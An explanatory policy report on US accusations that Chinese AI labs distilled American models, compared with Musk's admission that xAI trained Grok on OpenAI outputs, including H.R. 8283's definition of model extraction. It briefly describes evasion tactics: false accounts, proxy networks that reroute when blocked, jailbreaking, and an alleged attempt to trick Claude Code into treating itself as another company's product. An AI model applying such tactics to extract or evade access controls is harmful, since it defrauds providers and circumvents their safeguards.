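The same US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because attributing the progress to distillation makes American chip controls look more successful and Chinese engineers look less successful.

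Toner is probably the best independent witness on this. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she wrote that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely. She called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative". Some have also had other improper ways to learn from American companies. A federal jury had recently convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.

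Toner testified five months before the September advisory, and the agencies may have seen evidence she had not. Just Security, which favours sanctions, wrote after NSTM-4 that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese company. The advisory asserts that it is central but, at least for DeepSeek and Moonshot, doesn't estimate how much worse the models would have been without it. The experiments on distillation fit Toner's view better, since they suggest that a rival model's answers can speed up the later stages of training but can't replace pretraining or most reinforcement learning.

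The new defences may show better than more accusations would whether Chinese developers depend on answers from American models. If they do, their models should fall further behind as those answers get harder to collect. But the chip rule came at almost the same time and could also make them fall behind, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Z.ai may be the most useful company to watch, because it has some Chinese computing power of its own and the chip rule should affect it less than it affects Moonshot.

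## Is what Musk admitted the same as what Chinese companies are accused of?

Musk admitted that xAI had used the same technique, but he didn't admit to using false accounts or distilling on a huge scale, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing. He didn't deny these things either, because he wasn't asked about them. The US government mostly defines the offence by conduct but plans to punish only foreigners, so an American company could do the same things without facing sanctions.

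### How the two compare

The second column of this table lists accusations by US agencies and American AI companies. Beijing rejects these accusations. The other columns cover only xAI's use of OpenAI's models.

| | Accusation against Chinese companies | xAI's use of OpenAI's models | What the public knows about xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Training on American models' answers and reasoning, and using the models as graders | Training "partly" on OpenAI's models | The basic fact, from Musk |
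| Terms | Breaking competing-model clauses and bans on use in China | A breach, if OpenAI's terms bound xAI | Not whether they did |
| Access | APIs, cloud services, resellers and thousands of false accounts | Its own account, a supplier or a public dataset | Not which of these it was |
| Scale | From 150,000 to over 23 million exchanges per company with Claude | No figures | Nothing |
| Secrecy | Proxies that hide who is asking | Before the trial, xAI acknowledged only accidental use | Not whether it hid anything from OpenAI |
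| State's role | Beijing "likely" knew | No sign of one | No evidence either way |
| Use of the model | Commercial models, many of them open-weight, and possibly military systems | Grok, a commercial chatbot | Not which versions of Grok |

The evidence against xAI is better in one respect, because its chief executive admitted the practice under oath, while Moonshot has admitted nothing. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocking the claim that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 "in JUST 15 DAYS". Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to pretrain a frontier model, but it might be long enough to fine-tune one on Fable's answers.

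The most important difference is probably how the companies got access, though it is smaller than talk of fraud suggests. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists the American companies' own APIs among the routes Chinese developers used, along with premium subscriptions they bought in bulk and shared among teams. An xAI engineer could have used either under his own name. Other conduct in the advisory is plainly deceptive. Chinese companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a gray market of proxies that get around regional bans, and systems that automatically switched to another route when an American company blocked one. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

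xAI's reported use of Claude after Anthropic cut off its developers is closer to these accusations than anything Musk said about OpenAI. It would be deliberate evasion of a block, though there is no sign that it involved thousands of accounts.

In military use, the two cases differ mostly in which country benefits. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so Grok isn't purely a civilian product.

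### Where does the government draw the line?

The US government doesn't object to distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as writing in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. He said it was unacceptable to use "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology.

Axios takes Kratsios's distinction to create two categories. Small-scale or authorised distillation is normal, while industrial-scale distillation is theft if it involves fraudulent accounts, evasion or a breach of terms. But a company that trains on a modest number of another model's answers without permission is both small-scale and in breach. xAI may be such a company, and the distinction doesn't settle how to treat it.

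His April memorandum, NSTM-4, objected to jailbreaking and proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. A company that asks ordinary questions through one paid account uses neither method.

The bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, has the most exact definition. The version that Huizenga introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of these things:

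- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Querying can count as an attack at any scale. Officials may infer its purpose from its volume and pattern, from the use of coordinated accounts, or from how closely its timing matches the development of another model. Training that follows the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is never an attack.

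If xAI collected answers through an OpenAI account and trained Grok on them, it probably met this definition, even if it paid the full price and used its real name. If it instead downloaded a public dataset, it probably didn't meet the definition, because it didn't query OpenAI's models.

But the bill's penalties apply only to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. A company can qualify by having its headquarters in China or Russia, or by carrying out an attack from any other foreign country. The bill also protects only models with American owners, so it would not help a Chinese company if an American rival distilled its closed model.

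The joint advisory contains no general test for when distillation is malicious. In its summary, the agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but they describe what the Chinese companies do as aggressive and malicious. They give many examples of malicious conduct but don't say how much of it would put a company in that category, or whether a breach of terms would be enough.

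### What if an American company did it?

Suppose an AI company in Texas opens 20,000 accounts under false names, collects 15 million answers from a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms, and trains a competing model on them.

This closely matches the conduct described in NSTM-4, except for the jailbreaking. But Kratsios promised to share information about "foreign actors" and to explore ways of holding them accountable, so those commitments wouldn't apply. The rival could still use the best practices he promised to develop with industry, because a method for spotting 20,000 false accounts works wherever their owner is based.

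Under H.R. 8283, the Texas company's conduct would meet all three alternative conditions for an attack. But the government couldn't put the company on its public list of attackers or freeze its assets under the bill, because the company isn't foreign. A French startup could face both penalties if it sent a few hundred prompts from one account it had opened honestly and trained on the answers in breach of the terms.

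The advisory's title and accusations cover only companies based in China, but its recommended defences would work just as well against xAI. For example, the agencies tell AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and to compare suspicious activity across providers.

What counts as an attack therefore depends on conduct, but the government would decide whom to sanction by nationality. This is partly because the emergency powers law behind the proposed asset freezes reaches only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Prosecutors might still be able to charge the Texas company with fraud over the false names, and its rival could sue.

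Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, joins other critics who want the bill to require both account fraud and systematic extraction. Under that definition, neither the French startup nor an xAI engineer using an account opened without fraud would be an attacker, though both might owe damages for breach of contract. This definition is better than the bill's because it punishes deception without making every violation of a company's terms grounds for sanctions. It would still exclude the Texas company unless Congress also dropped the requirement that the attacker be foreign.

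### The charge of a double standard

*Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* notes that the public argument about distillation had mostly concerned Chinese companies until Musk testified. His testimony gave critics a strong example of an American company doing the same thing, but the main Chinese critics haven't used it.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) was published on 20 May, less than three weeks after Musk's testimony. It points out that two early chatbots, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, were trained on the outputs of GPT models. It also says that Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model in March without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor co-founder admitted this after developers found a Kimi label in the software's responses.

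These are poor comparisons. Alpaca and Vicuna were university research projects, and Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on. The commentary doesn't mention Musk's testimony, which is much closer to the accusation against Moonshot because xAI is a commercial rival that trained on a closed model's outputs.

Chinese officials have made the charge more broadly. In a statement of 27 July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard. The ministry claimed that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry repeated the charge after the September advisory and threatened countermeasures.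 The ministry's denial becomes less convincing the more common it says distillation is.

Shen reports that several AI experts outside the Chinese government also objected to the accusation against Moonshot, calling it "political" or "reckless" and pointing out that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted. The copyright argument applies to OpenAI's outputs as much as Anthropic's, so if Moonshot stole something by training on Claude, it's hard to see why xAI didn't steal from OpenAI.

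American companies made a milder argument in a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August. They said distillation was widely used for "model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Musk's defence was similar and also used the word "validation". But the companies accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern.

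Newsday reports that Anthropic considers distillation a problem when competitors "use it to acquire powerful capabilities from other labs" cheaply and quickly. That describes xAI as well as Moonshot, because it doesn't depend on nationality. OpenAI instead warned Congress against letting China advance "autocratic AI" by repackaging American innovation, a warning that doesn't cover xAI. OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but it has published no findings about xAI.

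### Do the replies justify different treatment?

Those who favour action against China argue that it matters who ends up with the capabilities. Just Security warns that they could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems, possibly without the original model's safety restrictions, through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Grok may also lack some of ChatGPT's restrictions, but Washington has far less reason to fear an American company under American law. This is a good reason to worry more about Moonshot than about xAI, but it concerns what happens to the model afterwards and doesn't make the copying itself more wrongful.

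Supporters also say that distillation undermines export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, calls it a loophole because China can distill closed American models instead of training its own. xAI can legally buy all the chips it can afford, so it has no export controls to evade. The argument is somewhat overstated even for China, since another model's answers can't replace most of the computing that a frontier model needs.

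Regional bans are another difference between the two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a developer there has to disguise itself or use a reseller even for ordinary programming help. xAI could have opened an OpenAI account in its own name. The deception makes the Chinese companies' conduct worse, but the ban would have led to some of it even without distillation. Counting false accounts therefore exaggerates how much worse the distillation itself was.

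The best argument for sanctioning only foreign companies is probably that American companies are subject to American courts. OpenAI can take xAI to arbitration, demand its documents and collect any award from its American assets, while a judgment against Moonshot might be impossible to collect. But the damages cap in OpenAI's business contract could make its remedy against xAI nearly worthless.

Together, these arguments justify stronger measures against the Chinese companies, but they don't justify calling distillation theft when Moonshot does it and standard practice when xAI does, unless "theft" refers only to the false accounts. Treasury Secretary Bessent came close to limiting it that way in July, when he threatened sanctions for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". But he was speaking only of Chinese firms, and he didn't say what would cross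 that line.

### What had Musk said about Anthropic's accusations?

Musk had ridiculed Anthropic when it accused the three Chinese companies in February. According to the Fudan commentary, he wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes another post, from 23 February, in which he called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and said it had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements".

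He exaggerated, since Anthropic had agreed to one $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies of books, not training on them.

Musk treated distillation as ordinary in both the posts and his testimony. But he wasn't a neutral critic, because Anthropic had cut off xAI's developers the month before. He didn't mention this in the quoted posts. He also didn't address Anthropic's complaint about the false accounts, which doesn't depend on how Anthropic got its own training data.

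### Has anyone in government cited the testimony?

No American official or legislator, and no Chinese spokesperson, appears to have cited Musk's answer in the debate over distillation. NSTM-4 and the House committee's vote on H.R. 8283 came a week before he gave it. American officials could have cited it later, in the July accusations against Moonshot or the September advisory, but the advisory mentions xAI's models only as targets of Chinese distillation.

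It is more surprising that Beijing hasn't used Musk's admission. The Commerce Ministry said in September that American companies distill too, and a sworn admission from one of the best-known American executives would have supported that far better than its unnamed examples. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's reply to the same advisory, which credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength" and didn't mention Musk either. Even Chen and Zhang's article in the state-run Global Times, published eight weeks after the testimony, quoted his February post instead. The post may have been more useful because it attacked Anthropic, and the article was about Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba.

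The testimony doesn't seem to have changed any government's policy. Its one clear practical effect was that OpenAI cited it as a reason to stop supplying models to Cursor. The American measures since April have all targeted foreign companies, and nobody in Congress appears to have proposed extending H.R. 8283 to American ones.
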